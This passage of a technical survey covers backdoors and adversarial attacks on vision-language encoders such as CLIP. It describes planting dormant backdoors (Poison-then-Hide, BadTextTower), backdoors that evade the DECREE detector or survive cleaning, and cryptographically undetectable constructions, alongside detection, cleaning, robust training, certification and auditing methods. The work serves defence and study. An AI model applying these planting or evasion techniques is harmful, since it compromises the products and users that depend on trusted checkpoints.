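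The 2026 survey *Safety in Embodied AI* describes BadVision, a 2025 attack in which a backdoored image encoder makes vision-language models report things that aren't in the picture. A vision-language model can also have a backdoor even if its image encoder is clean. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) describes an attack that poisons the model's training data and leaves the image encoder unaltered.

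*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., November 2026) presents a three-stage backdoor attack. The backdoor stays dormant until a builder fine-tunes the encoder, and fine-tuning on clean data is enough to activate it.

1. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of the encoder, as a builder might, and searches for a trigger that works on all of them but not on the original.
2. They train the encoder on the builder's likely task and on the backdoor together.
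3. They train it to stop responding to the trigger, and release it.

In the main test on satellite images, the trigger almost never worked on the released ResNet-50 encoder but worked 87% of the time after fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues also tested a harder case, in which the attacker and the builder had different satellite datasets. The success rate was then 61% for CLIP and 56% for DINOv2. If we count only the images that the trigger changed to the target class, the rates were 49% and 40%.

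The attacker has to guess the builder's task fairly well. A backdoor prepared with house numbers caused 45% of images to be classified as the target when the builder also fine-tuned on house numbers, but only 0.04% when the builder used handwritten digits. A backdoored checkpoint released for general use is therefore less likely to harm a builder with an unusual task, but an attacker can predict that some builders will use satellite images or medical scans and prepare for those.

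### Detecting a backdoor without labels

Older detectors examine classifiers. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small pattern for each class that makes the classifier assign every image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the classifier is suspect. An encoder has no classes, and testing a classifier built on it works only if the attacker's target is one of that classifier's classes. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) built three classifiers on one encoder whose backdoor targeted the digit 1. Neural Cleanse flagged the classifier for digits but not those for traffic signs and everyday objects.

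Their own method, DECREE, relies on the crowding that Carlini and Terzis measured. On a clean encoder, stamping a set of random images with the trigger raised their average cosine similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29. On a backdoored one it rose from 0.24 to 0.99. DECREE doesn't know the trigger, so it searches for one. It stamps each image *x* with a pattern *t* through a mask *m*, whose values between 0 and 1 set how much of each pixel to replace:

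$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,t$$

It then looks for the smallest mask that makes the embeddings of the stamped images nearly identical:

$$\min_{m,\,t}\;\|m\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{average}\;\cos\big(f(x'_p),f(x'_q)\big) > 0.99$$

Here $x'_p$ and $x'_q$ are any two of the stamped images. DECREE flags the encoder if a mask amounting to less than a tenth of the picture is enough. It doesn't need labels or knowledge of the attacker's target, and in one test it worked with images from a different dataset than the one used in training.

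Feng and colleagues tested the detector DECREE on 444 encoders. It flagged 330 of the 333 backdoored ones and 2 of the 111 clean ones. These error rates are low, but most flagged checkpoints could still be clean if backdoors are rare. If one public checkpoint in 1,000 had a backdoor, the same error rates would give about 18 false alarms for every true detection. A flagged checkpoint therefore needs further examination before anyone concludes that it was tampered with.

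DECREE is designed to detect a fixed patch that works on every image, and it may miss triggers spread across the whole picture or attacks with a weaker effect. When Feng and colleagues trained a backdoor to avoid making the embeddings alike, it escaped detection, although its success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. That lower rate could easily be enough for an attacker who wants to get pictures past a filter.

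The yellow sticker example shows why such evasion is possible. The sticker could raise an image's "harmless" score above its "harmful" score while leaving the rest of the embedding unchanged. Pictures of knives and kittens would then both pass a two-caption filter, but their embeddings would remain very different, so DECREE would find no crowding. If the sticker caused crowding, DECREE would flag the encoder whether or not anyone had planted the behaviour.

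Jin and colleagues tested DECREE on Poison-then-Hide, using five encoders before fine-tuning and five after, and it flagged none of them. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the fine-tuned models but suspected the wrong classes. A newer detector, CLIP-Inspector, flagged all five backdoored CLIP models. Repairing them with the trigger it reconstructed cut the attack's success rate to 2.15% and left accuracy at 95%. However, CLIP-Inspector works only on CLIP, and five models are too few to establish a detection rate, because a detector that missed a third of such backdoors would still catch all five about 13% of the time.

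Other recent methods check each input while the product is running, rather than checking the encoder beforehand. *DEFUSE* (2026) uses public image generators to reconstruct a picture from its embedding, then checks whether the reconstruction has the same meaning as the original. If a triggered photograph of a ship has the embedding of a truck, the reconstruction should show a truck. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) needs no extra data or training, which helps because most builders don't have their encoder's training data. Jin and colleagues tested neither method, but they found that DeDe, an earlier detector that also relies on reconstruction, rejected 79–89% of clean inputs, which would make most products unusable.

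### Backdoors that no test can find

Better detectors may not solve the problem in general. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The paper gives two main constructions, which hide the backdoor from different kinds of inspection.

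One type of backdoor uses digital signatures and works with any classifier. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a routine that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the classifier's answer; otherwise, the classifier answers as usual. Without the key, finding even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ would require forging a signature. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It covers only inspectors who are limited to querying the model, and someone who reads the weights might notice the checking routine.

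The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone with all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that fills a network's only hidden layer with random numbers and trains just the output layer. The attacker replaces the random numbers with others that contain a hidden pattern, but otherwise trains the network normally. Adding the secret key to an input reverses the network's decision. Telling the two sets of numbers apart would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction for a simple network with ReLU units relies on a different assumption.

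These theorems show that no general test can certify every model as free of backdoors, but not that real backdoors are undetectable. That would follow only if attackers used constructions like these, and the published attacks on encoders don't. BadEncoder pulls the embeddings of all triggered images towards one point, and DECREE detects the resulting cluster. The stronger theorem covers classifiers with one random hidden layer, whereas CLIP has many layers, all trained. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. But nobody has proved that it can't be extended to encoders like CLIP, so it should still lower a builder's confidence in a clean scan.

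*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples cannot plant a rule for what counts as a trigger if that rule is too hard for any defender to learn. If training on those examples makes the model respond to the right inputs, then training has learned the attacker's rule. A defender with equally many examples, each marked as a trigger or not, could run the same training and learn the rule too.

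The proof assumes that the defender already has those marked examples, and collecting them may be the hardest part. It covers reconstructing the trigger rule but not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who writes directly to the weights or controls the random numbers, as in the 2022 constructions. Kaneko's experiments agree with the theory, but they used language models rather than image encoders.

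### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A builder who can't rule out a backdoor might try to remove it. Continuing the original contrastive training on clean data hardly helps. After Bansal and colleagues did this with 100,000 clean pairs, the backdoor still worked 99.8% of the time, because nothing in the clean data contradicted the link between the patch and "banana".

CleanCLIP adds a second objective that trains the encoder to embed each image close to an altered copy and each caption close to a reworded copy. These comparisons stay within one modality, so they weaken links between images and text that have no basis in the image. The table shows the results for a model trained on 3 million pairs and backdoored with a patch trigger.

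| Treatment | Attack success (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 19.1 |
| Original contrastive training, clean pairs | 99.8 | 18.5 |
| Second objective alone | 0.9 | 13.1 |
| CleanCLIP (both objectives) | 10.5 | 18.1 |
| Training on 50,000 labelled images | 0 | 40.9 |

The accuracy in the last row isn't comparable with the others because it comes from a classifier trained for ImageNet, not from zero-shot classification. On the stronger CLIP model that Bansal and colleagues had poisoned, CleanCLIP reduced the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 17% and accuracy from 58.4% to 57%. Someone who can keep uploading different pictures would still succeed about once in every six attempts. When CleanCLIP used 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch still worked 53% of the time in the smaller model.

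CleanCLIP works best when its alterations resemble the trigger. Singh and colleagues replaced the usual patch of random noise with coloured stripes, and the backdoor still worked 62.3% of the time after cleaning. In a related attack that laid stripes over the whole image, CleanCLIP worked once stripes were added to its alterations, but it still failed against a text watermark. Builders don't know which trigger an attacker has used, so they can't reliably choose alterations to match it.

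PAR is an alternative that doesn't require guessing the trigger. It trains the encoder to move its embeddings a set distance away from those of the suspect version, while a contrastive loss on clean image-caption pairs keeps images and captions matched. A large enough change should break the planted link, and the clean data should restore only the useful ones.

| Trigger | Success before cleaning (%) | After CleanCLIP (%) | After PAR (%) |
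|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of random noise | 99.2 | 14.2 | 6.3 |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 99.4 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| The word "Watermarked" in red | 95.6 | 42.4 | 18.1 |

In these tests PAR lowered ImageNet accuracy by about four percentage points, roughly as much as CleanCLIP did. It also works with generated images and captions, so the builder doesn't need real clean data. But it deliberately changes every embedding, so the builder would have to rebuild existing search indexes. *Neural Antidote* (2025) cleans CLIP by adjusting the text prompts instead, and reports an average attack success of 0.39% over seven attacks. That can help zero-shot classification, but it wouldn't help a product that reads only the image vectors, because such a product doesn't use the prompts.

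In Bansal and colleagues' results, fine-tuning on labelled images appears to be the most effective way to remove a backdoor, yet Jin and colleagues' Poison-then-Hide uses the same step to activate one. The results are compatible because Jin and colleagues optimised their backdoor for fine-tuning, while those Bansal and colleagues removed were not designed to survive it.

Cleaning can also seem to work and then fail when the model is trained further. Jin and colleagues took a fine-tuned model and removed neurons that ordinary images seldom activate, which cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 20% but lowered accuracy from 93% to 62%. When they trained the model further to recover its accuracy, the attack's success rate rose to 48%. MIMIC, which trains a new encoder to imitate the useful behaviour of the old one, reduced the success rate to below 4%, but fine-tuning raised it again to as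 much as 47%. A builder who cleans an encoder should therefore repeat the tests after the last round of training, on the version that will go into the product.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, looked for methods that provably remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their starting point is an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, pick a random number *u*, ask the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then ask it to add the two answers:

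$$(x+u)+(y-u)=x+y$$

The program never receives the original question, so an error planted for that question has no effect. With three questions and a 15% error rate for each, the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a wrong final answer very unlikely.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to prediction models and prove that it removes backdoors when the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions, such as shallow decision trees. They assume nothing about the model except good average accuracy, which a builder can check. But the method requires a rule that gives the answer to one question from the answers to random others, as the equation does for addition. Nobody has such a rule for photographs, since we can't work out the correct embedding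 of one picture from the correct embeddings of a thousand random others.

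## What robust training and certification can guarantee

A provider can train the encoder to withstand small changes to its input, whereas compressing images or checking for unstable embeddings, as described earlier, leaves the encoder unchanged. A builder can also average the encoder's output over many noisy copies of an image, which provably limits how far that average can move when the image changes.

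An encoder has empirical robustness if known attacks failed against it in tests. It has certified robustness if a proof covers every change within a stated bound, including changes that nobody has tried.

An empirical result shows that a particular attack, with particular settings, failed on a certain share of the test images, but not that the next attack will fail too. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, the chatbot LLaVA with a robust encoder called FARE had an average caption score of 39.0 under one attack with a perturbation bound of 8/255. A stronger attack with the same bound reduced the score to 13.0.

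A certificate guarantees that no change within its bound can alter the model's answer for a given image, whatever method the attacker uses. It does not show that the answer is correct, and each new image needs its own certificate.

### Training an encoder on altered images

In adversarial training, each step searches for the change within ε that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. According to the review *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), the standard form of this training destroys CLIP's zero-shot ability because it breaks the match between images and texts. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the captions in the training. Let *x* be an ImageNet photograph of class *y*, and let $s_k(x)$ be its score with the caption for class *k*. TeCoA solves

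$$\min_f\;\sum_{(x,y)}\;\max_{|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon}\;-\ln\frac{\exp(s_y(x+\delta))}{\sum_k\exp(s_k(x+\delta))}$$

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two problems with this objective. It uses only ImageNet's captions, so the encoder may get worse at everything else. It also depends only on the direction of the embedding, so the length can drift, which matters to chatbots that use the vectors without rescaling them. Their own method, FARE, uses no labels or captions. It keeps the embedding of every altered image near the one that the original encoder $f_0$ gave the unaltered image:

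$$\min_f\;\sum_{x}\;\max_{|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon}\;\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|^2$$

The allowed changes include no change at all, so this loss also keeps unaltered images near their old embeddings. Existing products can therefore use the new encoder without retraining. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if an embedding of length ℓ moves by a distance *m*, its cosine similarity with any text changes by at most 2*m*/ℓ. This bound is not a robustness certificate, because nobody has proved that *m* is small for every altered image.

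Both methods start from a trained CLIP model and needed only two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. The original TeCoA used a bound of only 1/255 and a two-step attack, according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), so Schlarmann and colleagues retrained it with a ten-step attack and larger bounds. The table gives zero-shot accuracy (%) on ImageNet and averaged over 13 other datasets.

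| Encoder (training bound) | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, unaltered | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
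| FARE (4/255) | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE's main advantage is on unaltered images outside ImageNet. Its half-point lead over TeCoA in the last column comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class test of tissue images on which FARE scored 50.2%, no better than guessing. Some large drops in accuracy are also not visible in the averages. On unaltered satellite images, FARE trained at 4/255 got 18.3% right, compared with 62.6% for the original CLIP.

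Schlarmann and colleagues put these encoders into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model. With the original CLIP, an attack at 4/255 cut the caption score on the COCO dataset from 115.5 to 3.1. With the encoders trained at 4/255, the same attack cut the score from 102.4 to 40.9 for FARE and from 88.3 to 35.3 for TeCoA. They also tried to make LLaVA output six chosen sentences, such as advice to sell stocks, using 25 images for each. At 4/255, all 150 attempts succeeded against the original CLIP, and none succeeded against the encoders trained at that bound.

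*Robust CLIP* concludes that targeted attacks on users "are no longer possible" with its FARE encoder, but an empirical test can't show that. Zero successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, and *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reports that targeted attacks on FARE largely succeeded at a perturbation size of 8/255.

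### The strongest encoders of 2025 and 2026

Later encoders withstand attacks much better because their developers used altered images throughout training on web data. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie et al., 2025) trained ΔCLIP in this way on roughly a billion image-text pairs. ΔCLIP correctly classified 74.8% of unaltered ImageNet pictures and 60.0% when attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. In the same attack test, TeCoA scored 42.5% and FARE 35.4%.

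ΔCLIP is also larger than those two encoders and was trained on different data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, it scored 46.1%, against 77.5% for OpenAI's CLIP. Robust training may not explain that lower score, since an ordinary OpenCLIP model scored 46.5%. Adversarial training often adds five to ten times the usual amount of computation, which limits who can repeat the work.

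*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* tested two similar encoders, AdvXLCLIP-L and the larger AdvXLCLIP-H, in LLaVA. The researchers trained the projector and language model to work with them. The table gives COCO caption scores and, in the last two columns, accuracy on TextVQA, a test of questions about text in images.

| Encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 | Captions, 8/255, stronger attack | TextVQA, unaltered (%) | TextVQA, 8/255, stronger attack (%) |
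|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 42.9 | 0 |
| FARE | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 17.9 | 31.0 | 5.7 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 102.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 16.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.7 | 109.7 | 87.8 | 57.2 | 42.3 | 17.8 |

These encoders lost almost no performance on unaltered images, but even the best of them lost more than half its caption score under the stronger attack. The researchers attribute FARE's lower scores to the requirement that its embeddings stay close to CLIP's. Their comparison can't isolate that cause, because the AdvXLCLIP encoders also had far more adversarial training. An encoder without the requirement but trained only on ImageNet did worse than FARE under the stronger attack.

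Training the rest of the chatbot on altered images helps only if the encoder is already robust. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, this training raised average question-answering accuracy under the stronger attack from 25.9% to 30.2%. With the original CLIP, it nearly halved the caption score on unaltered images and produced no measurable robustness. Wang and colleagues also got an unusable model when they tried this with ordinary CLIP.

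Providers who can't afford to train from scratch still fine-tune existing encoders. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) reports a method that is more accurate on unaltered images than TeCoA and FARE in most of the paper's tests.

### Why no single bound fits an encoder

Anyone who trains a robust encoder has to choose a bound. Zhang and colleagues argue that every choice is wrong for some images. Their argument has four premises:

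1. An encoder that is robust within ε gives nearby embeddings to any two images that differ by no more than ε.
2. If a harmless-looking change can be larger than ε, an attacker can use it to get around the protection.
3. If a change smaller than ε can turn one picture into a different one, the encoder must give both pictures nearby embeddings.
4. Some harmless-looking changes are larger than some changes that produce a different picture.

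Any ε is therefore either too small to cover some attacks or so large that it forces the model to treat different pictures as alike. To support the fourth premise, Zhang and colleagues give an example around ε = 0.3, or about 77 of 255 brightness levels. There, a larger change leaves a picture looking much the same, while a smaller one makes it visibly different. Even shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can turn a value at a sharp edge from black to white, the largest change possible, and nobody would notice.

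The argument extends the work of Tramèr and colleagues, who altered handwritten digits to make people read them differently. With changes bounded at 0.4, people changed their reading of 37% of the digits altered by a program and 88% of those altered by hand. One classifier was certified to label at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change within that bound. Consistent with its certificate, it kept the original label for 96% of the program-altered digits, but it agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the hand-altered digits. The proof was correct but relied on the assumption that a digit's true label never changes within the bound.

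Tramèr and colleagues prove that a measure of distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Such a measure would improve on the largest pixel change, but anyone who had it could already classify a new image correctly by finding its nearest labelled example.

The argument rules out a bound that gives complete protection, but a small bound can still be useful. A bound of 4/255 is about 19 times smaller than 0.3, and few changes that small replace the subject of a photograph. Larger attacks remain possible, but people can see them more easily. Even a modest bound can sometimes allow the subject to change. Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of 16/255 that made a picture of a cat look like a patterned shower curtain.

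The argument also does not imply that robust training will cause more collisions in practice. Tramèr and colleagues studied final classifications and say that their result implies nothing about a network's internal features. In the experiments by Engstrom and colleagues described earlier, adversarial training made collisions between unlike images harder to produce.

### Bounding how far an embedding can move

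Zhang and colleagues also object that certification applies to classification tasks, not directly to an encoder that serves many products. Later work partly answers this objection by bounding how far the embedding can move, then working out what that bound guarantees for one task. The bound can differ from image to image, so nobody has to choose one ε for all images.

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the classifier's most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved a tight robustness guarantee for this method that applies to classifiers of any size. A small change to the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions mostly overlap. If the most common answer is far enough ahead of the others, it will therefore stay the most common after the change.

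For an encoder, the builder averages the embeddings of the noisy copies instead. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) used this approach to certify classifiers that learn from a few examples. In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) apply it to CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP. Let *c* be the average cosine similarity between an image's embedding and those of its noisy copies, and let $S=(1+c)/2$. The noise has standard deviation σ. If an attacker's change has a total length of at most *r* (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes), the smoothed embedding of the altered image has a cosine similarity with the original embedding of at least

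$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)-1$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The bound applies when $\Phi^{-1}(S)$ is greater than *r*/σ.

A second formula translates this into a guarantee for zero-shot classification or retrieval. Suppose that the image has cosine similarity *a* with the winning caption and *b* with a rival, and that the two captions have cosine similarity ρ with each other. The winner stays ahead as long as the altered embedding's cosine similarity with the original is above

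$$\sqrt{1-\frac{(a-b)^2}{2(1-\rho)}}$$

### From embedding shift to a safe margin

The photograph of a dog from the earlier example, with embedding (2, 3, 6), has cosine similarities of 20/21 with the dog caption and 19/21 with the wolf caption. The two captions have a cosine similarity of 8/9 with each other. A third caption, "a photo of a teapot", has the embedding (2, −2, 1) and cosine similarities of 4/21 with the photograph and 0 with the dog caption.

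Suppose that the photograph's noisy copies have an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with it, so *S* = 0.99, and that σ = 0.5. For a change of total length 0.25, the bound on the cosine is

$$2\,\Phi(2.326-0.5)-1\approx 0.932$$

The embedding can therefore turn by at most about 21°. Whether that is safe depends on the rival caption.

| Rival caption | Lead of "dog" (*a* − *b*) | Cosine needed | Largest safe turn | Largest certified change |
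|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a wolf" | 0.048 | 0.995 | 5.8° | None |
| "a photo of a teapot" | 0.762 | 0.842 | 32.6° | 0.46 |

The builder can say that no change shorter than 0.46 will make the product label this photograph a teapot. They can't make any similar claim about the wolf, because even with no attack the bound allows the smoothed embedding to turn by 11.5°. Both rows use the same encoder and photograph, but the guarantee also depends on the captions, which the builder has to supply, so a provider can't certify an encoder for every use in advance.

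Real encoders show the same pattern. Xia and colleagues added small networks before and after each frozen encoder to make its embeddings more stable under noise. On pictures from 50 ImageNet classes, a classifier built on SigLIP 2 was right 97.7% of the time, and 81.3% of its answers were both right and certified against changes of length 0.5. When SigLIP 2 searched for the captions of COCO photographs, these figures fell to 67.7% and at most 16.0%, because many captions resemble each other.

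These certificates cover only very small changes. Xia and colleagues limit the total length (L2 norm) of the change, whereas most attacks in earlier sections limit the change to each value separately. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 1/255 gives a total length of about 1.5, and changing every value by 16/255 gives about 24. A certificate of 0.5 therefore doesn't rule out an illusion that changes every value by only 1/255.

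Certification is also slow. Xia and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each image. At the 3.4 milliseconds per image mentioned earlier for CLIP, processing those copies one at a time would take about 34 seconds.

The chatbot tests used only eight copies of each picture for smoothing. Under one attack at 16/255, smoothing raised LLaVA's accuracy in classifying pictures from 3.8% to 87.2%, compared with 24.8% for FARE and 29.0% for TeCoA without smoothing. This is a strong empirical result, but the changes were far too large for the certificates to cover. The attacks also kept their original configurations, so one designed to defeat the smoothing might succeed more often. When Xia and colleagues directly attacked a smoothed CLIP's embeddings with changes of length 8, only 5.4% of the embeddings kept a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the originals.

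A chatbot's answers are harder to certify because they can differ in wording without differing in meaning. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate classifier to sort the answers into groups, such as harmful and harmless, and certifies the group rather than the exact wording. The guarantee requires a known limit on how often that classifier makes mistakes.

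### Threats outside the bound

Robust training and smoothing address small changes to an image, but not stickers or printed patches. The visible patches that Huang and colleagues tested defeated even adversarially trained encoders. Many backdoor triggers also change an image too much for these methods to cover. A white square covering 5% of a picture changes it far more than the certificates allow, so a backdoored encoder could have valid certificates for all its ordinary images.

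Misleading words also remain a problem. When Wang and colleagues attacked their robust chatbot with ordinary pixel changes, the changes began to form writing.

A perturbation bound may not limit an attacker who plants an item in a search index. An advertisement designed as a hub, for example, doesn't have to resemble any earlier picture, so the attacker can change it freely as long as it still looks like an advertisement. Robust image encoders also leave the text encoder exposed. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) makes both encoders robust, with some loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs. None of these methods prevents someone from reconstructing private text from stolen vectors.

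Errors that occur without an attack need separate tests. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared ordinary and robust versions of CLIP on natural variations in classification, segmentation and questions about images, and the robust version did worse in most cases. A builder whose users have no reason to attack the product could therefore make it less reliable by switching to a robust encoder.

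## Auditing an encoder before deployment

An audit tests stated claims about a model against stated threats. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define AI audits similarly in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific requirements. No test can answer a question as broad as whether an encoder is safe, so the auditor must first break it into narrower claims. The record for each claim needs six parts. The examples below come from an online marketplace where sellers upload their own photographs.

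| Part | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What should be true | Sellers can't push a photograph into searches it has nothing to do with |
| Threat | Who or what could make it false | A seller who has downloaded the same encoder and alters photographs |
| Access | What the auditor can see and change | The weights, the upload software and a copy of the search index |
| Test | What the auditor does | Plant 50 altered photographs and run 3,000 past searches |
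| Pass mark | The result that counts as a pass | Planted photographs reach the top ten in at most 3 searches |
| Remaining doubt | What could be wrong after a pass | Better attacks, or searches unlike past ones |

The auditor should set the pass mark before running the test, because afterwards it's tempting to decide that the result was good enough.

A benchmark scores encoders on a fixed set of inputs, which is useful for comparing them, but it doesn't specify a threat or a pass mark. In red-teaming, people try to make a system fail in any way they can think of. They may find problems that nobody had thought to test for, but if they find none, the result is hard to interpret without a record of what they tried. An audit can use benchmarks to test claims about accuracy and turn a red team's discoveries into new claims to test.

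### Specifying each test with DIFE

Researchers usually test a backdoor on the task they designed it for. Xiang and colleagues developed a method called DIFE (Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation) to find out whether the same backdoor works when a product uses the checkpoint differently. DIFE produces a table with a row for each checkpoint and a column for each deployment interface. Before filling in a cell, the auditor specifies:

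- the output that the product reads (image vectors, text vectors or the image-text score)
- how the trigger gets in, such as a patch on a photograph or a string in a search query
- what counts as success for the attacker
- the images, queries or candidates in the test
- the clean condition for comparison, if the measure is a difference
- the measure itself

The auditor then marks the cell "not applicable" if the interface does not use the relevant output, the trigger cannot enter through the interface's input, or the attacker's success is not defined for this product. If the measure is a difference, the auditor also marks the cell "not applicable" when the clean condition is not defined.

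An attack that doesn't apply to an interface is different from one that fails there. A tool that finds duplicate photographs takes no text, so a text trigger can't enter it. Scoring the attack as zero would wrongly suggest that the checkpoint had resisted it, and would also distort averages. If a backdoor always works in the one interface where it applies, counting four other interfaces as zeros would lower its average success rate from 100% to 20%.

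Xiang and colleagues applied DIFE to five published attacks and to their own, BadTextTower. The first three columns show the attack's success rate, and the last shows the change in how often the attacker's target came first.

| Backdoored checkpoint | Zero-shot classification | Classifier on image vectors | Image-text retrieval | Reranking for a text query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 0.0001 | n/a |
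| Liang-BadCLIP | 0.9994 | 0.9992 | 0.0001 | n/a |
| Poisoning by Carlini and Terzis's method | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0001 | n/a |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0971 | n/a | 0.0009 | −0.025 |
| Bai-BadCLIP | 0.0973 | 1.0000 | 0.0010 | n/a |
| BadTextTower | n/a | n/a | n/a | +0.965 |

The top three checkpoints would fail an audit of a classifier that reads image vectors but pass an audit of image-text retrieval. A pass therefore applies only to the interface the auditor tested.

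Zero-shot classification and image-text retrieval both use the image-text score, so this difference can't be entirely due to which output a product reads. The classifier may be easier to fool because a photograph with a trigger only has to match the target caption better than nine other captions, whereas in retrieval it may have to outrank genuine photographs of the target. The paper also lists several possible triggers, collections and measures for the retrieval test without stating which combination gave 0.0001. A marketplace shouldn't take that figure as evidence that photographs with triggers will stay out of its search results.

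The result for Bai-BadCLIP with image vectors is also puzzling, because that backdoor needs both a trigger and a learned prompt, and a classifier on image vectors uses no prompt. The attack's original test is also called downstream classification, so the figure may come from a version that kept the prompt.

### Swapping clean and backdoored encoders

DIFE also includes the swaps of clean and backdoored encoders mentioned earlier. Let $a_{00}$ be the attack's success rate with both encoders clean, $a_{10}$ with only the image encoder backdoored, $a_{01}$ with only the text encoder backdoored, and $a_{11}$ with both backdoored. The shares of the effect due to the image encoder, the text encoder and their combination are

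$$\frac{a_{10}-a_{00}}{a_{11}-a_{00}} \qquad \frac{a_{01}-a_{00}}{a_{11}-a_{00}} \qquad \frac{a_{11}-\max(a_{10},a_{01})}{a_{11}-a_{00}}$$

DIFE attributes the backdoor to one encoder if that encoder's share exceeds 0.70 and is at least 0.20 above the next largest share. The total effect, $a_{11}-a_{00}$, must also be at least 0.05 in absolute value. For BadEncoder, the four success rates were 0.0988, 0.9998, 0.0988 and 0.9998, so the image encoder's share is 1 and the text encoder's is 0.

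ToxicTextCLIP shows why the minimum effect matters. The four rates for this attack were all between 0.0009 and 0.0013. Each formula gives 0.5, but the shares are meaningless because there is almost no effect to divide. They therefore can't show whether the backdoor is in the text encoder, as one might expect because the attack poisons the captions in the training data.

Xiang and colleagues used the swaps to predict which interfaces each backdoor would affect. All four predictions that named a single encoder were correct. This support is weaker than it seems because the predictions and the check overlap. The success rates with both encoders backdoored are the same figures as in the main results.

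Both parts of DIFE require a known trigger, and the swaps also need a clean checkpoint. DIFE can therefore measure how far a known backdoor reaches, but it can't discover an unknown one. A builder whose checkpoint was modified from one they trust could still swap encoders between the two to find which encoder causes a suspicious change.

### A backdoor in the text encoder

None of the five published attacks gave the attacker reliable control through the text encoder. Xiang and colleagues built BadTextTower to test whether such a backdoor was possible. They changed only the text encoder, so that a query about cars would act like a query about aeroplanes when it contained a meaningless four-letter trigger. Without the trigger, queries kept their meaning and classification accuracy was 98%.

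The test used searches of 5,000 photographs from the COCO collection, 250 of which matched the attacker's target. Across 200 queries about cars, adding the trigger raised the share of searches that ranked a target photograph first by 52.5 percentage points. The share with one in the top five rose from zero to 100%. In one case, the highest-ranked photograph of an aeroplane moved from 886th to first.

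The backdoor also affected a product that uses CLIP to choose the best of several generated images. A clean image generator made 500 sets of six pictures, each set containing one target picture. The clean encoder chose the target in 24.8% of the sets, and the backdoored one chose it in all of them. But a classifier that read only image vectors gave the attacker's answer 0.17% of the time, so an audit of the image encoder would have missed the backdoor.

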